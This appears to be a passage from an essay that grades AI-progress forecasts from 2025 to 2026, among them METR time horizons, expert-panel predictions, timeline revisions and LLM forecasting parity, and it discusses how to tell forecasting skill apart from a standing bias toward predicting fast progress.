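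Some forecasts of faster AI progress failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. One sign would have been a 50% *time horizon* of eight hours by August. This measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. The horizon was doubling every 135 days instead of the historical 210, but it was still well short of eight hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

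Published scorecards can suggest either bias, depending on which forecasts their compilers choose. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions. Four of the five that had settled by September had failed, all because progress was slower than predicted. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would outsmart any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so this small sample reveals little about forecasters in general. The State of AI Report team graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate could reflect great skill or none, depending on how likely the events were.

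### The expert panel and a faster 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute began a longer-running survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in summer 2025. Its second round, described in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares several of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026.

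| Measure | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath | Below Todd's own 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

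The median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one batch of problems soon after the survey closed.

Todd found that experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters and the public, though all three groups generally underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. However, grading forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they did. Because a record score can only rise, a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in April, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Most panellists also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

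Several of Todd's forecasts were too low because of a single judgement about how fast AI would improve. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Todd dates the first solution to September, and in November an Anthropic researcher working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis.

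djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the six months to early December. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The 32 solutions are nothing like 32 independent tests of a forecaster, because most depend on a few models passing the same threshold of ability. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe one release, on 6 October, that covered 372 problems from about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed to a single model. Someone who gave such a breakthrough 15% instead of 5% gains odds of 3 to 1 from the whole episode. The share of problems solved carries some further information, because a forecaster could have expected a breakthrough and still been wrong about how far it would reach.

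A 5% forecast isn't wrong merely because the event happened. According to Alexander, top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, but some experts see no problem to explain. The AI Digest results for 2025 are an exception to the underestimation on benchmarks.

Whether AI progress in 2026 counts as fast also depends on the measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. The projection for September was 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, while Naam's estimates from the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some of the gap may be due to tasks that nobody could have completed, and Anthropic may be further ahead. Still, a forecaster who expected fast progress would have scored better than a cautious one on a question about benchmarks,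 but could have scored worse on a question about work inside these two companies.

### Revised timelines

Several forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the METR time horizon was growing faster than the forecasters had thought. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of the time horizon required, from three years to one. At the new estimate of one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August their forecasts became only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

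The largest revision followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, five months earlier than in the "AI 2027" scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

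The same month, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revisions that followed the METR report, along with the views of many sceptics. When forecasters react to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

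These revisions can reveal a bias in the earlier forecasts, but they can't show who was right about the arrival date, because the forecasts haven't resolved. Someone who gives a 50% chance of arrival before 2029 should expect their estimate after the next piece of news to average 50%. If they expected the news to raise the figure, they should have raised it already. Years of revisions in one direction would therefore suggest that a forecaster reacts too little to news. Three such revisions in a single year of fast progress are much weaker evidence, especially since the AI Futures Project had lengthened its timelines in 2025.

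### The extrapolation to parity

In early 2026 Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, estimated when AI systems would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best systems were 0.017 behind in Brier score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had scored 0.117, and a version of Grok 4.20 tested a year later had scored 0.102, an improvement of 0.015. At that rate, the gap would close 0.017/0.015 = 1.13 years after October 2025, in late November 2026.

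The parity date is very sensitive to the estimated gain. An improvement of 0.010 a year would put parity in mid-2027, and 0.020 would put it in August 2026. Bastani and colleagues gave a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They also projected parity in June for questions from data series and in August for market questions. The overall date can be later than both because the best system on one kind of question need not be the best on the other.

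The institute's finding of likely parity came in July 2026, four months before the extrapolation's central date. This was an easy success, because the forecast interval covered 22 months and the finding meant only that the test could not separate the two sides. Like other forecasts, the extrapolation also depended on the pace of AI progress.

### Insight or a habit of predicting speed

The bold forecasters may have done well in 2026 because they understood how AI develops. Or they may always predict fast progress and happened to be right in that period, much as the economists in Denrell and Fang's study became known for one extreme prediction. More questions on which progress turned out to be fast can't distinguish these explanations, because the forecasters would do well on them either way.

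Questions on which progress turned out to be slow are more useful for telling insight apart from a habit of predicting fast progress. Suppose a forecaster with insight is right on 80% of both fast and slow questions, while one who always predicts fast progress is right on 80% of the fast ones and 20% of the slow ones. A correct answer on a fast question favours neither explanation, but a correct answer on a slow one favours insight by 4 to 1. Scoring only the slow questions would create the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, since a permanent sceptic would get them all right. A forecaster shows insight by predicting fast progress on the questions where it happened and slow progress on the rest.

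In the 2025 survey, the AI Futures Project's staff did particularly well compared with other respondents on hacking, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. But Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. All three had expected too much progress on those benchmarks.

Intermediate predictions provide more evidence of skill, especially if someone could have expected fast progress without foreseeing them. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. It correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, and got the size of the largest training run of 2024 about right. The political and cultural forecasts were much less accurate. Kokotajlo overestimated AI propaganda and AI's power to change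 political opinions, and expected the internet to split into ideological camps. Most of these errors were predictions of changes that didn't happen, which fits a habit of expecting too much change outside technology.

The mechanisms forecasters give for their predictions are harder to judge. In March 2025 Todd named four sources of progress, including larger training runs and letting models think for longer, and argued that all four would keep working through 2028. So far they have, but several of Todd's numbers were still too low. The central mechanism in "AI 2027" is AI speeding up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it behind schedule in February 2026, but by November the group judged it well ahead. Even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The group was right that this mechanism would matter but wrong about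 the timing.

A simpler explanation is that the successful forecasters extended trends that others doubted. Nardo attributes much of their advantage in forecasting capabilities to taking trend graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. This can be real skill, because it brings forecasts closer to the best attainable ones. But a rule that extends the trend has the same skill, and in the 2022 tournament it beat most individuals. To show a deeper understanding, a forecaster would have to beat that rule when the trend changes, as it apparently did in late 2026.

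The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.
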